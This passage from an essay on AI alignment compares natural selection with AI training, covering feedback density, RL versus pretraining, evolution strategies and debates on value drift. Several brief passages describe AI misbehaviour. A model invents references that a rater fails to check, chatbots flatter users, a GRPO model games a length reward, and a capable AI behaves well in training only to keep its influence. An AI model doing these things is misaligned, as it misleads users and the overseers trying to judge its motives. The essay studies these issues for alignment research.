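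MacKay's figure assumes that every position adds to fitness independently, which is often untrue of real genes. Still, the gap between 0.29 and 10,000 rules out any simple statement that evolution learned "about a bit" per generation. Whatever the total, only part of it could shape what people want, because selection also acted on teeth, immune cells, kidneys and everything else that affects reproduction.

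### Backpropagation and the loss on each token

Gradient descent needs the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* for every weight. Estimating these derivatives by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take billions of runs for a single update. *Backpropagation* computes them all with one forward pass and one backward pass.

Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies its input, 2, by the first weight, 3, to get 6, then multiplies that by the second weight, 0.5, to get an output of 3. The correct output is 5, so the squared error is 4. The backward pass starts at the error. As the output rises from 3, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The output rises by 6 for each unit added to the second weight, so that weight's derivative is −4 × 6 = −24. For the first weight, the pass multiplies −4 by 0.5 (the effect of the middle value on the output) and by 2 (the effect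 of the weight on the middle value), which gives −4. Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the error, and raising the second would reduce it six times as fast. Multiplying local rates in this way is the chain rule of calculus. A large network has many more local rates, but the backward pass reuses each intermediate result, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the network's size.

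In pretraining, the error comes from every token of the text:

*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*( token *t* | all earlier tokens )

If the model gave probability 1/4 to the token that came next, that token contributes 2 bits. A 1,000-token text with an average loss of 2 bits per token therefore supplies at most about 2,000 bits. This is an upper limit because some of that information isn't useful elsewhere. For example, no amount of training would let a model predict the surname a novelist happened to pick.

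Now suppose that the model writes the 1,000 tokens itself and gets one mark, pass or fail. If it passes with probability *p*, the mark carries on average

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because nearly every mark is the failure that anyone would have expected. The text then carries up to 2,000 times as much information as the mark in the first case and about 25,000 times as much in the second.

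The ratio is larger for current systems, which work for longer before they get a score. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a token supplies up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning problem that takes over 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a long software engineering task might take a million tokens to supply its one bit. The article notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. It also notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that some of the information in pretraining text, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value.

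### How one score reaches every token

Averaged over many attempts, the outcome-reward update given earlier is the *policy gradient*:

∇*J* = E[ *R* · Σ ∇ log *p*( token *t* | prompt and earlier tokens ) ]

*J* is the model's expected score, and E is the average over attempts. Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇ log *p* for each token, and the single score *R* multiplies all of these gradients.

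One popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It replaces *R* with the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model tries an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right twice, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the model began one of the correct attempts by multiplying the wrong two numbers, then noticed and started over, the tokens of that false start also get +1.73. Training can correct this only over many attempts. If false starts are more common in failed attempts, their negative scores eventually outweigh the positive ones. If all eight attempts fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

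### Few bits, aimed at the task

Two groups used these counts to predict that a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to hold everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights. A run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, which is ample room, and it learned as well as the full model did. The same reasoning gives at most 5.3 million bits for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

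In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further, training just 13 numbers (26 bytes in all) in a model with 7 billion weights. This raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, with a loss on every token, raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, the two methods reached 95% and 84%.

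The denser signal did worse here. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution mixes the steps that matter with accidents of wording, without marking which is which, so a model that imitates it has to store both. Scores on the model's own attempts carry at most one bit each, but over many attempts they correlate only with the features that affect success. Thirteen numbers are too few to store arithmetic, but the model had already learned it in pretraining and needed only a small change to use it reliably. Qwen models responded better to these small updates than Llama models did, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

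*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pretraining supplies a great many bits, mostly about things other than the task, while every bit from a pass-or-fail mark is about the task. The essay adds that training a model token by token on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although the signal is far denser. It also accepts that a sparse signal can change a model only a little. For example, nobody could teach a model English from scratch with pass-or-fail marks. A footnote sets aside the possibility that the reward measures the wrong thing.

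Natural selection resembles outcome-reward training in that its feedback was sparse but directly about the target. All of it concerned reproduction, yet people still came to want other things. Pretraining gives dense feedback, but on predicting the next token, which is not what developers ultimately care about. Anyone who relies on dense feedback to keep an AI's goals close to what its developers want therefore has to show that the dense part of the training signal is about what the developers want.

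### Making the signal denser

Developers can add information during an attempt, for example by rewarding separate steps. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses how much this helps in a simplified linear model, where only the last layer learns and each prompt has a single correct response of *N* tokens. If the model already has a reasonable chance of producing that response, rewarding outcomes works well. If it can do no better than guess, the number of attempts it needs with outcome rewards can grow exponentially with *N*. The paper proves that step rewards avoid this growth in the same setting. For example, with ten possible tokens at each position and a response of 20 tokens, a blind guess has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. A reward that checks the response after every token turns this into 20 separate searches among ten options, which take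 about 200 tries at most. Real language models are far from linear, and a reliable judge of partial answers is hard to build, but the theorem shows why a single reward at the end is a poor guide to unfamiliar behaviour.

*Distillation* gives an even denser signal. A student model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the next word in the text is "blue", the teacher might give 60% to "blue", 15% to "grey" and 5% to "clear", so the student also learns about the alternatives. In the on-policy variant, which Kevin Lu described in an October 2025 post in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* series, the student writes the text and each token is graded using the teacher's probabilities. This combines reinforcement learning's focus on the student's own mistakes with pretraining's feedback at every position. The extra information is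 all about the teacher, though, so a student that matches its teacher closely will also match its faults.

Better use of the existing signal also helps. In RLHF, a person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and less if it was predictable. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used their reward model's uncertainty to decide which comparisons to ask for, and updated both the reward model and the language model as the choices came in. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million choices. Since the one-bit limit still applied, the tenfold gain came from collecting more information per choice and making better use of it.

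### Evolution strategies on language models

Natural selection gives sparse feedback and acts indirectly, through a genome, so we can't tell from the human case alone which of the two made human values diverge from reproductive fitness. *Evolution strategies* help to separate them. Like evolution, these algorithms select among variants by overall score, but the variants are altered copies of a network's weights, with no genome in between.

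Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every weight of models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and had the copies answer questions. They then moved the original towards the noise that had scored well:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · (1/*N*) · Σ *Z*ₙ *ε*ₙ

Here *θ* stands for all the weights, *α* for the step size, *N* for the number of copies, *ε*ₙ for the noise added to copy *n*, and *Z*ₙ for its score relative to the others. The method needs no backpropagation and suits goals that depend on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to make a model's answers agree with what the model reports about its own knowledge.

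The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. One 3-billion-weight model rose from 10% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with the best reinforcement learning run. Across seven models, the average gain was 36 percentage points with evolution strategies and 21 with reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that most of this evidence comes from one dataset, and that Qiu and colleagues did not look closely at what the models lost as training continued.

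It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because each copy's score shows only how performance changes in one random direction, while the gradient has a separate component for every weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) derives the resulting error for small changes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, the expected squared error of an estimate from *N* directions is about 16.8 million / *N* times the squared length of the true gradient. With *N* = 30, the noise is roughly 750 times as long as the true gradient.

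Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found out where the noise goes. They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, once with evolution strategies and once with GRPO. Accuracy on the tasks was similar. On Countdown, for instance, the model started at 20.5% and reached 75.1% with 100 rounds of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But the weights had moved very different distances. In directions that hardly affect the score, evolution strategies amount to a random walk, and the theory of random walks predicts a distance of √(*α*²*dT*/*N*) after *T* rounds, where *d* is the number of weights. Entering the experiment's settings (*α* = 0.00075, *N* = 30, *d* = 4 billion) gives almost exactly the distances that the researchers measured:

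| Rounds | Predicted for a pure random walk | Measured, evolution strategies | Measured, GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Nearly all of the movement was therefore undirected, like genetic drift in a population, and only a small component was useful. Most of the undirected movement did not hurt performance on the task being trained, but it had some effect on other tasks. Training on mathematics changed the model's answers to chemistry questions far more under evolution strategies than under GRPO (0.62 nats of KL divergence against 0.01). After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. A test of following instructions showed the opposite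 pattern, and results varied a lot between runs.

Both methods received one score per response, so sparse feedback can't explain the difference between them. GRPO also had backpropagation, which identifies the weights that affect a given output and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Discussions of feedback density tend to conflate the amount of feedback with the use of a gradient. Davis's optimist blames sparse rewards for the loose fit between fitness and human desires, but natural selection also had no gradient and relied on blind variation. That may explain some of the looseness, and training on outcome rewards with backpropagation would remove that part even if the rewards were just as sparse. The experiments measured accuracy and changes in output, not values, so this is only a possibility.

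In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to their starting point, while models trained with evolution strategies never did. The researchers' explanation is that such a trick rarely survives random changes to the weights, so a method that scores many randomly altered copies of the model tends not to reinforce it. The test covered only one model on one simple task, but the result counts against the idea that selecting on scores alone must lead to worse proxies than following a gradient.

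Pretraining by the same method is much more demanding. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 and found that large populations were necessary. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained with backpropagation, but the two networks had different designs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. They also proved that, if the noise is small enough, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. Selection among variants of a network can thus do roughly what gradient descent does, but it needs many more trials. This conclusion doesn't extend to selection among genomes, because every variant has to act through development and a lifetime of learning.

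### Pope's count of brain updates

The comparison should also include learning within a lifetime. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates (more precisely, 1.26 billion) for each step of evolution. He calls these assumptions conservative. He uses the count to explain why human abilities took off once culture let people pass on some of what they learned. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives each generation, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

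The ratio of 1.2 billion compares numbers of updates, and it holds for information only if one brain update carries as much as a whole generation of selection. Pope assumes that an update probably carries more, because the brain probably uses a stronger learning method, but he doesn't measure either quantity. The ratio of information also depends heavily on which estimate for selection is right. If a brain update carries one bit, 20 years of learning supply about 4 billion times as much information as a generation does at Kimura's rate, but only about 126,000 times as much at MacKay's. If an update carries a hundred-thousandth of a bit, 20 years of learning supply about 12,600 bits, not much more than MacKay's figure for one generation.

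The comparison is also between one brain and a whole species. A generation of selection draws on the lives and deaths of everyone in the population, and its results go into a shared gene pool. Brains learn many of the same things, such as how to walk or what rain feels like. Pope is probably right that lifetime learning takes in far more information than selection does, given how much reaches a person through the senses, but the factor of a billion has no firm basis.

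### Bits about outputs and bits about motives

Most of what a child learns in those 20 years is about the world: which dogs bite, what words mean, how far a ball will roll. Only a little of it bears on what the child will come to want. Training data has the same unevenness, and the totals above don't reveal it. Evidence distinguishes between two hypotheses, *A* and *B*, only to the extent that they predict different things. The amount is

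log₂[ *P*(data | *A*) / *P*(data | *B*) ]

bits. Let *A* be that a model is trying to give true answers, and *B* that it is trying to give the answers in the marking key. Wherever the key is correct, both kinds of model would write the same words with the same probability. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a million such answers, with billions of bits about vocabulary and facts, contain no information about which of the two motives the model has. A single question with a mistake in the key would be more informative. If the first kind of model gives the true answer to it 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time, seeing the true answer supplies about 3 bits in favour of *A*.

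## Why human values came apart from genetic fitness

Writers on both sides of the debate have offered four main explanations for why what people want differs from what selection favoured: nobody had a concept of genetic fitness, the brain's rewards responded to proxies for it, each generation has to learn from scratch, and selection corrects mistakes slowly. Each explanation's implications for AI depend on whether the cause would still have operated if selection had edited brains directly or had received feedback on every action.

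### A goal nobody could have had

Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Pope argues from this that selection could not have favoured people who valued genetic fitness more than others did, because selection can spread a trait only if individuals differ in it, and people who could not think about genetic fitness could not value it.

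An equation from the geneticist George Price makes the point exact. If children take after their parents faithfully, one generation of selection changes the average level of a trait *z* by

Cov( *w*, *z* ) / *W*avg

where *w* is a person's number of children, *W*avg is the average number, and the covariance is positive if people with more of the trait have more children. Suppose that three people like honey with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and have one, two and three children respectively. The covariance is 2/3 and the average number of children is 2, so the average liking for honey rises by a third, from 2 to 2.33. If all three value genetic fitness at exactly zero, the covariance is zero too, however strong the selection.

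Selection shaped reward circuitry around things ancestral people could learn about, such as food and mates. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if that circuitry also led people to value genetic fitness once they discovered it. He compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by considering how much information a genome would need to specify different goals. Food and pain act on the senses, so a genome can specify an interest in them with little information. But nothing early humans saw or heard showed them that DNA exists or how their actions affected its spread. To make them care about spreading their DNA, the genome would have needed to contain a model of DNA and of what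 influences fitness. That is a lot to fit into a billion bits that must also specify how to build the body's organs.

Even the concept of genetic fitness would have been of little use on its own. Yudkowsky points out that biologists have only recently understood the full range of causes of reproductive success, including reciprocal altruism (helping those who will help in return) and costly signalling. A hunter who cared only about spreading his genes, but didn't know about reciprocal altruism, might refuse to share meat with an unrelated neighbour and go hungry the next time his own hunt failed.

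But the lack of a concept of fitness can't be the whole reason why so few people put descendants above everything else, because people have long had a concept quite close to it, the number of their living descendants. Jacob Cannell, who argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution was a success, points to the old command to "be fruitful and multiply" and to the nobility's talk of bloodlines. Anyone who could count grandchildren could want more of them, and people surely differed in how much they wanted them, so selection had some variation to work on. Another part of the reason may be that, on Turner's account, a genome has no reliable way to find the learned concept of a descendant in a brain and attach a reward to it.

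Direct access to brains would have let selection strengthen an existing wish for descendants, which would have weakened this cause somewhat. But neither direct access nor more detailed feedback to genomes would have given anyone the concept of a gene. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, shows how little these two differences matter here. Gradient descent set its weights directly while it played against itself. Those games conveyed nothing about what its developers cared about apart from winning at Go, so it had no chance to form a concept of their other goals.

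Human writing is full of discussion of honesty, kindness and what people hope for from AI, so a language model can form these concepts during pretraining. Pope rightly regards this as a major advantage over the human case, but it comes from the content of the training data, not from the number of optimization levels or the density of feedback.

People can understand a concept without adopting it as a goal. They have understood genetic fitness for decades, but almost nobody has made it their aim in life. In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers to imagine that someone offers to kill them now and use their atoms to build an entity that does nothing except spread their genes. A person who valued fitness above all would accept at once. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

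This shows that understanding a goal isn't enough to make someone pursue it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a learner has the concept while training is still shaping its values. A student who first hears of inclusive fitness at twenty has already been rewarded for other things for twenty years, and her reward circuitry does not respond to the thought of her genes spreading. A developer, by contrast, can reward a model for acting on a concept it already has. The model could then come to value that concept or a similar one, such as whatever its raters will approve of, depending on whether training ever distinguishes the two.

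### Drives before understanding

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain the proxies. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to have offspring would need to understand that winter is coming, that food will be scarce, and that it must eat to live and live to mate. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of this. Those with a slight compulsion to hide nuts survived more often, so the compulsion spread.

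Instincts like this are crude. In the few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

The human taste for sugar has a similar history, because selection can produce a liking much more easily than an understanding of nutrition. *Thou Art Godshatter* adds that a useful reward has to be close in time to the behaviour, even though the benefit for reproduction comes much later. An apple eaten in autumn tastes good immediately, whereas its sugar turns into fat, which helps the animal live through the winter to mate in spring and have young in summer.

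When early humans became able to plan, they used the ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky calls this a simple hack compared with rebuilding motivation around fitness. An engineer inventing a planning machine could have written down everything the old rewards implied about survival, made reproduction the machine's only goal, and removed the rewards. Selection can't redesign a working system this way because it proceeds by small changes that each have to improve fitness.

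In this account, one reason the rewards were proxies for fitness is that they had to teach a learner with limited knowledge, as the simulations of evolved rewards also illustrated. This reason depends heavily on there being two levels of optimization. More feedback would have helped selection tune the rewards, but the learner would still have needed proxies.

Even if selection had edited brains directly through small, beneficial changes, it would still have built new abilities on top of drives that had evolved earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of gradient descent, which strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour right away. They suggest that chatbots' flattery of users comes from something like a squirrel's urge to hide nuts, a drive that training reinforced because users often liked the result. This is an interpretation, and a model could also flatter people for other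 reasons. Dense feedback would have helped in the squirrel's case. If each forgotten nut had counted against the instinct, selection would have had far more information than which squirrels survived until spring.

A language model also learns in a different order. It learns about nutrition, winter and reproduction in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for completing a task. The squirrel is therefore a poorer guide to language models than to systems that learn everything through rewards from the beginning, although later rewards may not make use of what the model learned in pretraining.

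### Ice cream, told twice

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a proxy is ice cream. In the interview that Pope criticizes, he says that people evolved to want things like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle. Ice cream, which came later, combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment, and it suits human taste buds better than the foods they evolved for. He concludes that optimizing externally for one thing can produce something different internally.

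The chemistry isn't quite right. Honey is about 82% sugar and animal fat is nearly pure fat, so an equal mixture of the two is 41% sugar and 50% fat, more than twice as much of each as ice cream contains. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar mixture in their book. An alien that knew everything about the nutrients selection had favoured might predict that humans would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people buy ice cream instead. The lesson of this version is that even a good account of what a process selected for doesn't predict which particular things its products will want.

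Pope emphasizes that each person learns to want ice cream by eating it, because selection built only the circuitry that rewards sugar, fat and salt. To Pope, this is a learner doing more of what it was rewarded for, so he sees no mystery that would call for a new approach to building AI.

This account leads to his remedy, "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." If eating ice cream brought no reward, nobody would acquire the habit. He doesn't claim this is easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

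Critics reply that the remedy requires the trainer to know in advance which actions will turn out to be bad. Suppose that one kind of circuitry, *r*₁, rewards sweetness and another, *r*₂, rewards nutrition. The average difference in fitness between people with the two kinds is roughly

Σ *P*(food) · [ *F*(food, *r*₁) − *F*(food, *r*₂) ]

where *P*(food) is how often people encounter a food and *F* is the fitness that results from how each circuit makes them respond to it. If sweet foods were nutritious in every case that ancestral people met, the bracket is zero for all of those foods. For ice cream the bracket is not zero, but *P* is. The whole sum is therefore zero, and selection has no reason to prefer *r*₂.

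Neither difference changes this result. Feedback on every mouthful would have provided many more measurements of honey and figs, but none of ice cream. If selection could have edited brains directly, it could have installed any response to ice cream, but nothing in the ancestral environment would have shown which one to install. Of the causes of human drift, this one transfers most readily to AI training, because it requires only that the optimizer learn from a limited set of cases and that the product later encounter others.

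Developers have foresight, which natural selection lacked. They can invent situations a model has never met, see what it does, and withhold the reward if it behaves badly, much as someone could have tested how people respond to ice cream before it went on sale. This helps with cases that somebody thinks of, provided the rater can tell that the behaviour is bad. A rater who doesn't check the references in a report will reward a model for inventing them, even if the rater means to reward only honest work.

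### New training runs and old rewards

People who draw lessons from evolution often say that it trained humans to do one thing in the ancestral environment, and that humans do something else in the modern one. Pope replies that ancestral and modern humans come from separate training runs. He expects two systems trained on different data to differ more than a single system does when its conditions change. If he is right, treating our evolutionary history as humanity's training leads people to expect AI systems to be less stable than they are.

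The fresh start depends on the two-level arrangement and on death. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that death wipes out what each generation has learned. By contrast, the language model people use is the same network the developers trained. Directly editing human brains would also have removed this cause of drift, but only if selection had kept the edited brains instead of starting again with newborns. Denser feedback would not have affected the fresh start.

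Pope's description fits contraception less well than it fits ice cream. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women were taking it. All of them had grown up before it existed. Their desires had formed under earlier conditions, and acting on them now led to fewer children. The gap between desire and reproduction widened without a new training run. The example is imperfect, because these women had not grown up in anything like the ancestral environment and people had limited births in other ways for thousands of years. But it resembles a trained model meeting new conditions more than it does two separately trained models.

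The proxy problem also remains under Pope's redescription, because the same reward circuitry carried over between environments. If each human life is a training run, then selection designs the reward function, and what would otherwise be the learner's failure to generalize is a failure of reward design.

The rewards that AI developers design can be wrong for the same reason that a taste for sugar can be. They were chosen or fitted using one set of cases, and the learner then finds others. Pope's correction does matter for how AI might fail, because a model that stops learning at release can't acquire a new craving from a new reward, as a child can, unless it is trained again. During training, however, it can find actions that earn high reward and that the designers never considered.

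### How slowly selection corrects

Selection is still at work and might eventually produce people whose desires fit a world with contraception, but only two or three generations have passed since the pill appeared. Suppose that 1% of all copies of some gene are a variant that makes people want more children, and that this variant gives an enormous reproductive advantage of 20%. After two or three generations, its share would be about 1.6%. It would need some 25 generations, or over 600 years, to reach half the population. With a 2% advantage, it would need about 230 generations, or nearly 6,000 years.

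Researchers have measured selection on fertility in present-day populations, and the changes are slow. In a 2017 paper, Augustine Kong and colleagues studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Those with more of the gene variants associated with long schooling tended to have fewer children and to have them later. The average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues thought the full influence might be declining two or three times as fast. In 2010, Sean Byars and colleagues used records from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts to estimate how selection was affecting women there, and predicted that ten more generations of selection would lower the average age at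 first birth by about five months.

Neither study measured the desire for children. Contraception probably increases selection on that desire, because a liking for sex no longer leads as reliably to children. In the comments on Cannell's essay, one reader argues that groups with low fertility will be replaced by groups with high fertility, since selection corrects errors. Another replies that culture can change how many children people have much faster than genes can respond. Both could be right, on different timescales.

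This delay depends on both differences. Genomes change only when people reproduce, so direct editing would have allowed corrections within a single life. Feedback on every action would have revealed a mismatch long before grandchildren could be counted, though selection on genomes would still have had to wait for the next generation. A training process with dense feedback and direct access to the weights can correct a fault within minutes, but only while training continues and only if the fault lowers the score. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay the same until someone notices a problem and trains it further.

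### Has there been any drift?

Some critics argue that fitness was never a target that humans failed to adopt, because it only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a pigeon breeder lets long-tailed birds raise three chicks each and short-tailed birds one. The variants for long and short tails have fitnesses of 3 and 1, but the breeder is optimizing for long tails, not for fitness, and the numbers only measure how strongly. Natural selection has no breeder, and the traits it favours keep changing. Dark peppered moths did better than pale ones in English cities blackened by soot, but pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner, so the moths had no constant goal to inherit.

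The traits that selection favours are not arbitrary. Dark moths spread because birds ate fewer of them, and pale moths later spread for the same reason. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so it is reasonable to treat them as the criterion and colour as a means of meeting it. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against itself, a simple trick may win games early in training and lose them once the program has learned to defend against it, but winning remains the objective throughout.

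Soares accepts that evolution can't literally want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that if selection is too incoherent to have wanted people to stick to their genes, an AI might find human wishes just as incoherent, and might not care about them even if they were clear. This answers anyone who thinks evolution's lack of wants makes AI safer, but it doesn't show that an AI would regard human wishes in either way.

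The same critics also argue that people still want what selection favoured. Babies die without years of care, so a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. Selection also favoured wanting children and wanting to look after them. People limited the size of their families before contraception too. Anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because children are a burden to foragers for many years, while farmers can put them to work. People have always weighed children against other things, and most still choose to have some. In a 2022 poll, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. On this reading, human drives have been remarkably stable, and an AI trained to care about a single thing might keep caring about it even more reliably.

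This evidence counts against the idea that human desires suddenly became unrecognizable, but it is consistent with the more modest claim that the same desires have different effects in new conditions. A stable drive is reassuring only if it was for the right thing, and developers can't assume that it was when many possible drives would produce the same behaviour in training.

Cannell accepts fitness as the criterion and argues that humans score extremely well on it. If a typical great ape species is a mild success with a score of 1, he gives humans more than 10,000 because there are so many of us. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations that died out this way, but there are none. He also thinks the objection that people don't consciously aim at fitness misses the point, since evolution produced a vast population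 through several overlapping drives.

Critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even at the species' expense, rather than large numbers as such. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more children than non-carriers, but each percentage point of the population carrying it reduces everyone's number of children by 0.2% of the original level. Carriers outreproduce non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads to the whole population. The 20% reduction then outweighs the 10% advantage, and births are at 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of their original level. A population that was stable before now shrinks by 12% per generation. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though people would have more children if everyone carried it.

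Cannell replies that populations containing such a gene may lose out to others, so selection also acts above the level of the individual. He adds that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the precise one used. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue that continued the dispute, his critic returns to individual behaviour, arguing that people "very very obviously" fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes given the opportunities they have, and that they often do so knowingly and by choice.

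The two sides are largely measuring different things. Cannell compares the human population with extinction, while his critic compares people's behaviour with the best they could do for their genes. Both comparisons can be correct. Farming and medicine raised the number of survivors while people pursued food, comfort and the health of their families, so a large population doesn't show that people pursue fitness. It does show that people can have other motives without disastrous results for fitness, at least so far. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* treats the remaining disagreement as a question of how likely it is that evolved drives serve fitness only in conditions sufficiently like the ancestral ones. One species with a short history of advanced technology can't settle that. The world's fertility rate, which a commenter on Cannell's essay gives as 2.3 children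 per woman, is only slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

If people's failure to pursue fitness counts as value drift, its causes depend on the two differences to very different degrees:

| Cause of the drift | If selection had edited brains directly | If selection had received feedback on every action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a concept of genetic fitness | Weakens: it could have strengthened the wish for descendants, but not supplied the concept | Misses |
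| Rewards had to teach a learner with limited knowledge | Weakens: some behaviour would have needed no reward to teach it | Weakens: selection could have tuned the rewards better |
| Drives evolved before planning | Misses: small changes would still have built on old drives | Weakens: crude instincts would have been penalized at each failure |
| Proxy and target never came apart in ancestral conditions | Misses | Misses |
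| Each generation learns afresh | Removes, if the edited brains are kept | Misses |
| Correction takes many generations | Weakens: changes could have come within one life | Weakens: mismatches would have shown up sooner |

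## What selective breeding and human upbringing add

Natural selection also differs from AI training in that nobody chose what it selected for. Animal breeding gives some idea of how much this matters. A breeder picks the trait but can only decide which animals have offspring, so breeding, like natural selection, works through genes and gets sparse feedback. Learning within a human lifetime allows the opposite comparison, because it is direct and gets dense feedback, like AI training, but neither the child nor the parents choose what the brain rewards.

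### Christiano's case for breeding

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed comparing AI training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

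He gives little argument for this, but he had offered some reasons in an earlier exchange about MIRI's views. Natural selection was not directed at producing motives that would hold up in new conditions. Developers who want a system to care about one thing can train it on cases where other likely goals would lead to different behavior, or where the system seems to be unobserved. Docility is also a much easier target than a precise and complicated goal. And the trainer need not be much less capable than the trainee, because developers can use one AI system to help oversee another that is only slightly more capable. Christiano adds in the 2022 essay that no foreseeable way of building AI requires motives to survive a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, since training can continue as ability grows.

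In the same essay, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of ability, AI systems with very different motives would all score well in training, because scoring well helps a system keep its influence over the world. This limits the analogy, because a puppy that lets a child pull its ears is not trying to improve its chances of being bred, whereas a capable AI system might behave well for that sort of reason. Its good behaviour would then reveal little about its motives.

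### Forty years of farm foxes

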